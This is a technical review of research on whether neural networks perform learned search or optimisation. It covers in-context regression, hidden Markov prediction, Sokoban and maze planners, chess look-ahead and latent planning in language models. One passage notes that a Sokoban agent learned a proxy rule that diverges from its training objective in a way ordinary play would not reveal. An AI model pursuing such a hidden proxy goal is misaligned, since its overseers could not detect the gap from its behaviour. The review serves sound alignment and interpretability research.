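Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning, in two language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They used six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with up to 32 examples each. In one condition, the examples were in the prompt. In the other, they trained the model on the same examples, once each and in the same order, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values.

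Some of the similarities they list follow from this design, including the shared examples and the shared order. Their measurements are more informative:

- The prompt corrected more than 85% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected.
- The two methods changed the output of the attention layers in related directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes.
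- Attention to the words of the query was more like that of the fine-tuned model (0.44 and 0.43) than that of the original model (0.34 and 0.36).

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. On one of the sentiment tasks, SST2, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all questions correctly with examples in the prompt, so it would have got about that share of any group of questions right. It got 91.8% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning reached only 73.9% on this task, hardly more than the original model's 70.5%. Prompting with examples and fine-tuning gave such different results that they can't be the same procedure with the same settings.

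A cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, where 90 means unrelated. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random changes would almost never be this similar. But prompting and fine-tuning both help a model classify film reviews, which random changes generally don't, and changes that improve the same answers might resemble each other even if they are produced in different ways.

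Deutch and colleagues used a better baseline, measuring the same similarities in models with random weights, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. On five of the tasks, the similarity in attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models, so a model can get this score without having learned anything. The similarity in how attention patterns changed was somewhat higher for the trained model, about 0.22 against 0.15, though not on every task.

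Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues scaled each output to length 1 before subtracting the original output, so part of the original stays in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way if they are large enough, which is more than either average in the 2022 paper. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

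The way information flows between layers is another reason to doubt the stronger claim. In a forward pass, a layer's computation can depend only on the layers below it. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers above, because the error is computed at the final output and passed backwards. Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent without this dependence on higher layers. It turns each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token and updates that layer to reduce the prediction's error.

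| Similarity to in-context learning | Ordinary gradient descent | Layer-by-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention outputs, with scaling | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Change in attention outputs, without scaling | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention patterns | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Change in attention patterns | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The layer-by-layer version does better on three of the four measures. It clearly beats the untrained models on the change in attention patterns, but only narrowly on attention outputs. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues couldn't rule out that they rose for an incidental reason, such as this version's larger updates. I would take the result as a hint about which kinds of gradient descent are worth testing, but not as evidence that language models use this one.

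### The order of the examples

Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But language models often give different answers when the examples in a prompt change order. Shen and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent.

To measure the difference, they gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, 8 examples from a news classification task in 10 different orders and recorded how much the output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning.

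Deutch and colleagues replied that the problem goes away if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did in their fine-tuning. For our two pairs, with a learning rate of 0.25 and a start at w = 0, taking (1, 2) first moves w to 0.5 and then to 1.5, so the prediction at x = 3 is 4.5. Taking (2, 3) first moves w to 1.5 and then to 1.625, so the prediction is 4.875.

Shen and colleagues had anticipated this and tested two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either. But the sensitivity of these variants depends on the learning rate. In the example above, cutting the rate from 0.25 to 0.05 shrinks the gap between the two values of w from 0.125 to 0.005. Ruling out all such variants would require showing that no reasonable learning rate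 produces the observed amount of variation.

Order can also matter because a language model's attention is masked. Each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so the first example never receives information from the last. Suppose we add a mask to the two-layer network that predicted 4.125 at x = 3, without changing its gradient-step weights. The first layer then corrects each example using only that example and those before it. The network predicts about 4.41 when (1, 2) comes first and 4.5 when (2, 3) does. The argument from order therefore works against gradient descent on a whole batch, but not against every forward pass built from gradient steps.

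Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method, on four tasks with between 1 and 8 examples. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. But most pairs of fine-tuned models, taken from different learning rates and stages of training, also shared few of their top ten tokens. If two runs of gradient descent overlap as little as prompting and fine-tuning do, the low overlap can't show that in-context learning isn't gradient descent.

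Their fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over the examples and tended to overfit. It reached 42% accuracy on the news task with 8 examples and 69% with 512. They also tried updating only one matrix in a single layer, in case the model contains a smaller model that it trains as it reads, but this didn't match either. They couldn't search all the possible smaller models and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

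### Several algorithms in one kind of network

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes four algorithms in the same small network, depending on what it trained on and for how long. Much of this debate is based on the assumption that there is only one.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Take the sequence A, B, A, C, A, B, A. A simple predictor counts how often each state occurs and gives A a probability of 4/7. A better one counts what has followed the current state, A, which is B twice and C once, and gives B a probability of 2/3. Each predictor has a counterpart that uses the same counts to work out which of the training chains produced the sequence, then predicts from a memorised table for that chain.

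All the networks began by using the simple count. Those trained on few chains then memorised them, while those trained on many switched abruptly to counting pairs. Those trained on an intermediate number learned to count pairs, then memorised the chains later in training.

Gibson and colleagues identified these stages by comparing the network's outputs with the four ideal predictors, on the training chains and on new ones. They needed the new chains because a predictor that relies on memory fails on them. Some networks still matched two predictors, because both predictors gave all the states nearly equal probabilities. The researchers also examined attention patterns and cut individual connections, and found a different circuit for each of the four algorithms.

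This evidence doesn't support gradient descent, though it didn't test for it either. Counting pairs gives the probabilities that best fit the observed transitions, and the network computes them from those counts instead of approaching them in steps. This resembles solving least squares with the formula more than solving it by gradient descent.

*When Context Sticks* tests small transformers on prompts that switch from linear to quadratic examples partway through. The models had been trained on both kinds of function, in two variables, but never on a sequence that mixed them. The more linear examples came first, the worse the quadratic predictions were, and additional quadratic examples helped less and less.

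Gradient descent over the whole prompt would produce interference like this, but so would ridge regression or least squares. Suppose a network uses least squares to fit only the quadratic terms. The inputs are symmetric around zero, so labels from a linear function are uncorrelated with the squared inputs and pull the fitted coefficients towards zero. With ten examples of each type, the coefficients would be roughly half their true size. Shrinking them can reduce the error when there are very few quadratic examples, and in one of the networks, adding a few linear examples did reduce it in that situation. The study didn't compare its networks with regression formulas, so we can't tell whether the amount of interference fits any of these methods.

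How quickly the networks recovered depended on the order of their training data. The network trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest, and the one trained on both in random order recovered least. Least squares on a given set of terms produces only one recovery curve, so these networks can't all have been running it.

### Pretrained models on hidden Markov data

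*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different Dai from the 2022 paper) is the most direct attempt so far to identify an algorithm in pretrained language models. It uses hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and emits symbols that give only partial information about it. To predict the next symbol well, a language model may have to combine evidence from many earlier ones.

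They gave such sequences to 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 75 hidden Markov models and contexts of up to 4,096 symbols. As the context grew, the language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew all the true probabilities. The researchers also compared these predictions with those of several standard algorithms at different context lengths, and no single algorithm matched the language models under all conditions.

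They could rule out the Baum–Welch algorithm, which repeatedly re-estimates the probabilities of the hidden model, because it did well after only a few symbols, whereas the language models improved gradually. That left three families of candidate algorithms. Linear and non-linear n-gram methods predict from the last few symbols, while spectral methods use statistics about pairs and triples of symbols to track the hidden state.

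Conditions in which all the candidate algorithms predict well can't show which one a model uses. When the symbols nearly gave away the hidden state, the language model, the n-gram method and the spectral method had all converged on the ideal predictions after 1,024 symbols. When the state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the language model performed as well as the linear n-gram method after 64 symbols, while the spectral method was still behind after 4,096. Experiments that altered the activations of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, also favoured the n-gram methods.

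Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations that are "gradient-descent-like" and use a limited window of recent symbols. The evidence is stronger for the limited window than for gradient descent. Their linear n-gram family contains two versions that learn their weights by gradient descent and one that calculates them by ridge regression. All three predict from the same recent symbols, and the ridge version and one of the gradient versions minimise the same squared error, apart from the ridge penalty. With a long enough context, those two should reach nearly the same weights. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare them with the language model early in the sequence, before they converge, as Fu and colleagues did with the layers of their regression network.

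## What looking inside a network shows, and how it can mislead

Algorithms that give the same prediction can compute different intermediate values. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), the least-squares formula gives w = 1.6 directly, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25 passes through w = 1 and w = 1.375 on its way to the same value. Finding 1.375 in the middle of a network would therefore be a clue to which algorithm the network uses, though how good a clue depends on how the researcher found it.

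### Reading a number, changing it, and matching the weights

| Internal evidence, weakest first | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a quantity from the activations | The network has discarded the information | The network never uses the quantity, or the probe calculates it |
| Altering the quantity changes the output as predicted | The quantity is an unused by-product | Another algorithm uses the same quantity, or the alteration works by an abnormal route |
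| The weights match a known construction | Every algorithm that gives a different output for some input | Other descriptions of the same calculation |

In the two-layer network that performs gradient steps on these pairs, the second entries of the two example tokens are both 1 after the first layer. A probe could read these values, but a network might contain them and use something else to make its prediction. To test whether the next layer uses them, a researcher could change the second token's value from 1 to 2. The prediction at x = 3 will change from 4.125 to 4.875 if the next layer takes a gradient step, but will stay the same if the layer doesn't use that value.

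A successful alteration doesn't rule out other algorithms, because a preconditioned gradient step would also respond to the same change, though by a different amount. Matching the trained weights to weights constructed to carry out the proposed algorithm gives stronger evidence, since the weights determine the output for every input, including untested ones. In 2022, researchers averaged the trained and constructed weights of one-layer networks and found no loss in performance. But this test requires a network small enough for someone to have worked out such a construction.

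### Probes for the steps of a regression

Akyürek and colleagues used probes to read the sum of products from around layer 7 of a transformer and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. This is the weakest kind of evidence, though their design makes it better than it might look. They used problems with four unknown weights and trained a separate probe for each combination of layer, quantity and number of examples. Each probe took a weighted average over the token positions, using the same weights for every input, then passed the result through either a linear map or a small neural network.

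The averaging limits what the probe can compute on its own. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) have an average x of 1.5, an average y of 2.5 and a sum of products of 8. The pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) have the same averages but a sum of 7. A probe that averages the raw tokens equally can't distinguish the two sets, whatever its second stage computes. So when the probes succeeded deeper in the network, the transformer must already have done much of the multiplying.

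As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems where every weight was 1, so that it could ignore the examples and add up the components of x. They then gave it the usual data with random weights. Probes did significantly worse on its activations, which shows that they don't work equally well on every trained transformer. But this network could solve its training problems without the labels and may have discarded them, in which case no probe could have recovered the sum of products. A network that had to keep the labels for some other purpose would have been a fairer control.

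The small neural network recovered both quantities from the activations better than the linear probe did. A linear probe would have been enough for the researchers' constructions, so the trained transformer evidently stores these quantities in some other form.

The probes reveal little about which algorithm the network runs, because gradient descent and the ridge formula both use the sum of products and can end at the least-squares weights. Gradient descent's intermediate values, such as 1 and 1.375, would have been better targets because the formula never produces them. Akyürek and colleagues didn't alter either probed quantity to see whether the predictions changed, and they call this evidence preliminary.

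### Predicting what each layer does

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, started from a more detailed hypothesis. They trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do. The sequences came from simulated dynamical systems, in which a matrix turns each state into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new random matrix, so the network couldn't memorise one.

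In one dimension, such a sequence might be 1, 2, 4. It contains the regression pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Fitting y = wx to them gives w = 2, so the predicted next state is 8. But each token holds a single state, so the x and y of each pair are in separate tokens, as in one of the 2022 experiments. The researchers therefore predicted that early layers would copy each state into the token after it, a step they call token binding, and that later layers would improve the fit.

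They tested the first part with linear probes on seven-layer softmax transformers. The probes recovered the state at position 49 almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output at position 50, but the error rose quickly for earlier states. In other sequences the network saw only part of each state, so it needed several past observations in one token, enough for their combined length to reach that of the full state. The probes could recover observations 46 to 49 in networks trained on these sequences. This is better evidence than a single successful probe, because the theory also accounts for how the result changes with the task.

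Token binding is also the first half of an induction head, a known circuit that finds the earlier item most similar to the current one and repeats what followed it. Token binding therefore doesn't show that the later layers do regression. After 1, 2, 4, an induction head would average the states that followed earlier ones, 2 and 4, so it could never predict 8.

To distinguish the two, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. An induction head relies on the softmax to pick out the best match, so it should work less well after the replacement. When the states had enough dimensions, the networks predicted about as well as before, unless the replaced layer was the first. This is consistent with a network that copies tokens with a softmax and then does roughly linear arithmetic.

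For the later layers, they probed for the next state and for the current state after a correction for the curvature of the loss. In the running example, this correction means dividing the query, 3, by the sum of the squares, 5, to get 0.6. Multiplying 0.6 by the sum of products, 8, gives the least-squares prediction of 4.8. A network can approach 0.6 in stages, for instance through 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525.

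Both quantities became easier to read in deeper layers and after longer sequences. The result for the next state is weak evidence, since any network that improves its answer in stages would produce it. The corrected state is more specific to regression, but it doesn't single out gradient descent, because Newton-type methods also estimate the effect of dividing by 5.

Weights are easier to interpret as an optimiser in shallow networks than in deep ones. A trained layer of linear attention computed almost exactly one gradient step. For six-layer linear networks, the researchers found a version that had nearly the same error as the original but used 16 parameters per attention head in each layer instead of 3,200. They found this shorter version hard to interpret as an optimiser or to connect exactly with their construction, so they turned to probes.

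A mistake the networks made is more convincing to me than the probes would be alone, and it needs no reading of activations at all. —

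## Networks that plan, and whether their goal can be changed

The regression networks start from one value of w and improve it. A network that plays a puzzle game faces many possible sequences of moves, most of which fail, so it is a better place to look for search as the 2019 definition describes it. Researchers have studied networks that push boxes, solve mazes and play chess. For each network, we can ask whether it compares alternatives, how it chooses between them, and whether the same process could be used for a different objective.

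When an edit to a network makes it take a new route, the edit may have changed the network's goal or only its information about where the goal is. Both kinds of edit can produce the same behaviour. Similarly, someone walking to a shop for milk will change direction if they hear that the shop has moved or if they are asked to post a letter instead, but only the request changes what they are trying to do.

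### A planner for Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how one network plays the game. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without anyone programming in the rules or a search method. It received 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, 10 for finishing a level and −0.1 for every step.

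The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels store plans, and called them path channels. A high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right. Other path channels store the agent's own moves or combine several directions.

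Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover later ones. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square in different directions, keeping the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

To see how a plan forms, imagine a corridor of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7. The finished plan is "right" on squares 1 to 6. In a simplified version of the network, it forms like this:

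1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate "right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 6, next to the target.
2. Small sets of weights called plan extension kernels spread each activation to the next square, forwards from the box to square 2 and backwards from the target to square 5.
3. The same kernels then activate squares 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.

Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

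Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels, which stop paths from growing through the walls. The extension kernels also spread these negative numbers back along a path that hits a wall, which removes the dead end. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target reached a junction, went straight on, turned and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back towards the junction, and the network then extended the other branch until it met the path from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall. Across many levels, the same edit stopped the network from removing dead ends this way in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

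If two routes remain, short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one had a slight advantage that grew until the other was suppressed. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

The network develops alternatives, abandons those that fail and selects from the rest. That seems enough to call it a search, even though the network doesn't produce complete plans and compare them one by one. Four other networks that started from different random weights developed similar channels and kernels, so the mechanism was not an accident of one training run.

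### What happens when researchers alter the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step, while letting them recompute what they could from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also repeated the test on a random 37 of them, and the share still fell by 41.3%. The network evidently relies on stored plans and doesn't simply work out each move afresh.

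They also edited channels to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take:

| Channels edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent paths | 88.1% |
| Box paths | 86.3% |
| Agent paths | 53.2% |

The next-move channels had the highest scores, but these are the least informative about planning because the channels come just before the output. The box-path channels are further from the output, so their score is better evidence that the stored plan guides the agent. The channels for the agent's own path had the lowest score, partly because that path matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included cases where it was.

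Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had already found similar plans in another network of the same design. They counted a network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. For each square, they used probes to read the direction in which the agent would next enter it or push a box off it. The decoded plans grew from both boxes and targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route or assigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

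Bush and colleagues then tried to change whole routes. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to add a push or step toward the long one. Depending on the layer edited, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box. Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded in at most about a third of levels on average. This is stronger evidence of planning than a single altered move, because the researchers specified only the start of the long route and the network produced the rest.

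But the boxes still ended up on the targets. These edits changed the means, not the end.

### Short routes without a count of steps

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, and offer this network as an example. They contrast it with the regression transformers, which fit a line but don't act in an environment. They argue that the path channels contain both a plan and something like a value function, a measure of how good each action is. Targets strengthen the paths that lead to them, obstacles weaken the paths that hit them, and the network selects the strongest path.

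This measure omits one part of the training objective. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a longer route should score lower, but the path channels contain no such penalty. The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because that route connects first. If a path grows by one square from each end at a time, a route of 7 squares is complete after three rounds of growth and a route of 13 squares after six. By then the shorter route has usually suppressed the longer one.

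To test this explanation, the researchers gave the network a starting state in which routes of 7 and 13 squares were each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route because its path arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left to fill and the shorter had two, the network chose the shorter. The longer route's six extra pushes would have lost 0.6 points in training, but they did not affect the choice.

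The network may still be searching even though the penalty is missing. Few people would deny that breadth-first search, a standard method for finding a shortest path, is a search. It explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on. It can stop when it first reaches the target, without comparing the lengths of complete routes.

The penalty matters more to the claim that the network represents its objective. The network represents where the targets are, and its paths start from them. But it doesn't represent the penalty for each step, and its choices depend partly on biases unrelated to reward, such as a stronger connection for "down" than for "right" in one tie. Calling the activations a value function is therefore generous. On a strict reading of "explicitly represented", the network satisfies the search part of the 2019 definition much better than the objective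 part. "Mesa-optimiser" is a fair description on a looser reading, which also counts the regression networks even though they don't compute their loss.

The result also illustrates the worry behind the 2019 paper. Training rewarded short solutions, and the network learned a process that favours whichever path connects first. The two criteria agree on ordinary levels, so ordinary play would not reveal the difference. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it benign, and had to set the network's internal state by hand to expose it.

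The network can plan towards a target anywhere on the board, since every level puts the targets in different places. But this is like giving a regression network new examples, because the rule that boxes belong on targets stays the same, just as the squared error does. None of the experiments that Taufeeque and colleagues report, in the main paper or its appendices, changes the network's internal representation of a target's position or gives the network a different rule. They did make the planner better at the same task by multiplying some of its weights by 1.2, which let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide, when before it had failed above 15.

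To test whether the objective can be changed, a researcher would leave the channels that mark the targets alone and change how the planner uses them. For instance, they could try to make the network plan routes that clear boxes off targets. If a small edit achieved this and the extension, pruning and competition still worked, the search would have served a new objective. The search might still be limited to objectives about moving boxes from one square to another. An objective such as "make as few left pushes as possible" would require a way to count pushes, and the path channels don't provide one.

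### The maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to changing a network's goal. They studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right part. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

In about 5,000 mazes where the two destinations required different turns, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted which way it would go with 82% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it, so the network was more likely to pursue cheese that was visibly close. Mini and colleagues interpreted these results as evidence that the network has two goals that depend on context.

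Eleven channels about halfway through the network had activations that tracked the cheese's position. Replacing these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the crucial turn in 40% of mazes. Replacing them with ones from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

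The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen place. The network often walked towards that place and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well the further the place was from the usual path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped slightly, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

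Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "retargetable". Editing them does change where the network goes, but the edit resembles giving the network false information about where the cheese is, rather than a new goal. The researchers put a signal that normally marks the cheese's location in the wrong place, and the rest of the network responds to it as usual.

Another of their edits also seems to change the network's information, although it looks more like a change in motivation. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations while the network was running, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese. It often behaved as it would have if it had not detected any cheese there. Adding the vector did not make the network pursue cheese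 more, which is hard to explain if the vector measures how strongly cheese attracts it.

The best candidate for a changed objective is a vector that made the network more likely to go to the top-right corner. It shifted the balance between two destinations that the network already pursued. But the researchers made the vector by comparing a maze with a version whose open squares extended further up, so it may contain information about where the corner is. A clearer case would be an edit that made the network reliably go somewhere else while the 11 channels still marked the real cheese correctly.

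It is also unclear whether this network searches. Mini and colleagues looked for representations of goals and did not study how the network uses them to find a route. Their mazes contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares, and a solver never has to choose between two good routes.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied what the network does in one forward pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, each with a single winning line.

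In some chess puzzles, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the rook's destination should affect whether it chooses the knight move. The network has a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace those for one square with the activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this for the destination square of the player's follow-up move reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

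One attention head passed information from the destination square of the follow-up move back to the destination square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this connection would have reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could identify the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but it doesn't show that the network compares several lines. Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested for such comparison, which they said one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for it using 609 puzzles that had two about equally good lines. Disrupting the follow-up move in one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as it would if the network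 compared the two lines. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves, though the traces of the seventh were faint. Cruz still could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

The network's final choice doesn't always follow from its look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first in an intermediate layer, but the network's final output was a different, usually quieter move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found also appeared in these puzzles.

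The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. So the network contained a way to find the winning move and a score that favoured it, but its choice of move followed neither. Finding a search or a score inside a network is not enough to infer its goal.

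Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe moves. They altered the activations to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles on which it had dropped the right answer. On a broader set of puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

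Of the edits to these three networks, this one comes closest to changing a network's goal while leaving its look-ahead in place. But the edited network still plays to win, and is better at winning puzzles. The edit seems to have weakened a tendency that made the network play worse. It might also make threats harder for the later layers to detect, in which case it partly changes the information available to them. None of the three chess studies tried the stronger test of making the same look-ahead find the quickest way to lose.

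### Objectives given in words

The language models that Everitt and colleagues tested pursued different block-building goals depending on the prompt, with no change to their weights. A language model as a whole system therefore meets nostalgebraist's requirement that an optimiser be able to take on a new objective without retraining, even if it pursues some objectives badly.

The whole system includes the text the model writes, because each forward pass produces one token that becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that reasons in writing can list options, score them against the stated goal and reject the worst, so a search can take place over hundreds of passes even if no single pass contains one. The regression result was about a single pass, and what is true of the whole process may not be true of each pass.

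In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan without writing out intermediate steps. Suppose two paths lead from a starting point S, one through A and B to C and the other through D and E to F. The model receives the connections in random order and has to name the first step towards F. A and D look equally good from S, so the model has to trace the path back from F through E to D.

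Xu and colleagues trained models only on the final answer, with paths of a single length. They counted a model as able to plan a given number of steps if it did detectably better than guessing on paths of that length. A small transformer managed three steps, and much larger language models, including GPT-4o, managed up to five. GPT-5.4 reached seven when given examples in its prompt. Models trained on five steps could sometimes handle eight, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. Models trained to write out the path solved problems with twenty steps after very little training.

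The target can change from one prompt to the next, so the calculation is flexible in the same way as the Sokoban planner's, but the task is always to reach the named point. The small transformer can succeed without comparing options, because a path traced backwards from F never branches. Its attention patterns suggest that it did work backwards. The experiment shows several steps of goal-dependent calculation in one pass, but no scoring of alternatives.

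There is also some evidence that language models plan when writing ordinary text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it represents a word internally before writing it, and if that representation both causes the model to write the word later and shapes the words leading up to it. One prompt, which describes someone who handles financial records, ends just before "a" or "an". To choose "an", the model has to anticipate "accountant".

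The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually wrote "an" where it was needed. In this larger model, they found features, or patterns of activity, that represented "accountant" before the model had written the article. Suppressing these features made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", strengthening them made "an" more likely, whereas strengthening random features did not help.

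Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in which a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote a line ending in that word. Altering such features changed both the rhyme and the words before it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the rest of the line to fit it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that when a probe could read such plans, altering them did not always change the output. Whether it did depended on the model and its size.

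A planned word is part of a plan, like a square in a path channel. Replacing "rabbit" with another rhyme changes how the model completes the couplet, but the model is still completing a couplet. These experiments therefore don't show whether a single forward pass can use a new objective.

To test whether a network's goal can be changed, a researcher could keep a map of numbered points and the paths between them fixed, and change only the instruction. One prompt could ask for the first step towards point F, and another for the first step on the path with the highest total. The model would have to answer in one token, with no written reasoning. If it succeeded on kinds of instruction that were absent from its training, the researcher could copy the activations that carry the instruction from one prompt into the other. If the model then answered the copied instruction correctly, using the original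 map, its objective would have changed while its information about the world stayed the same.
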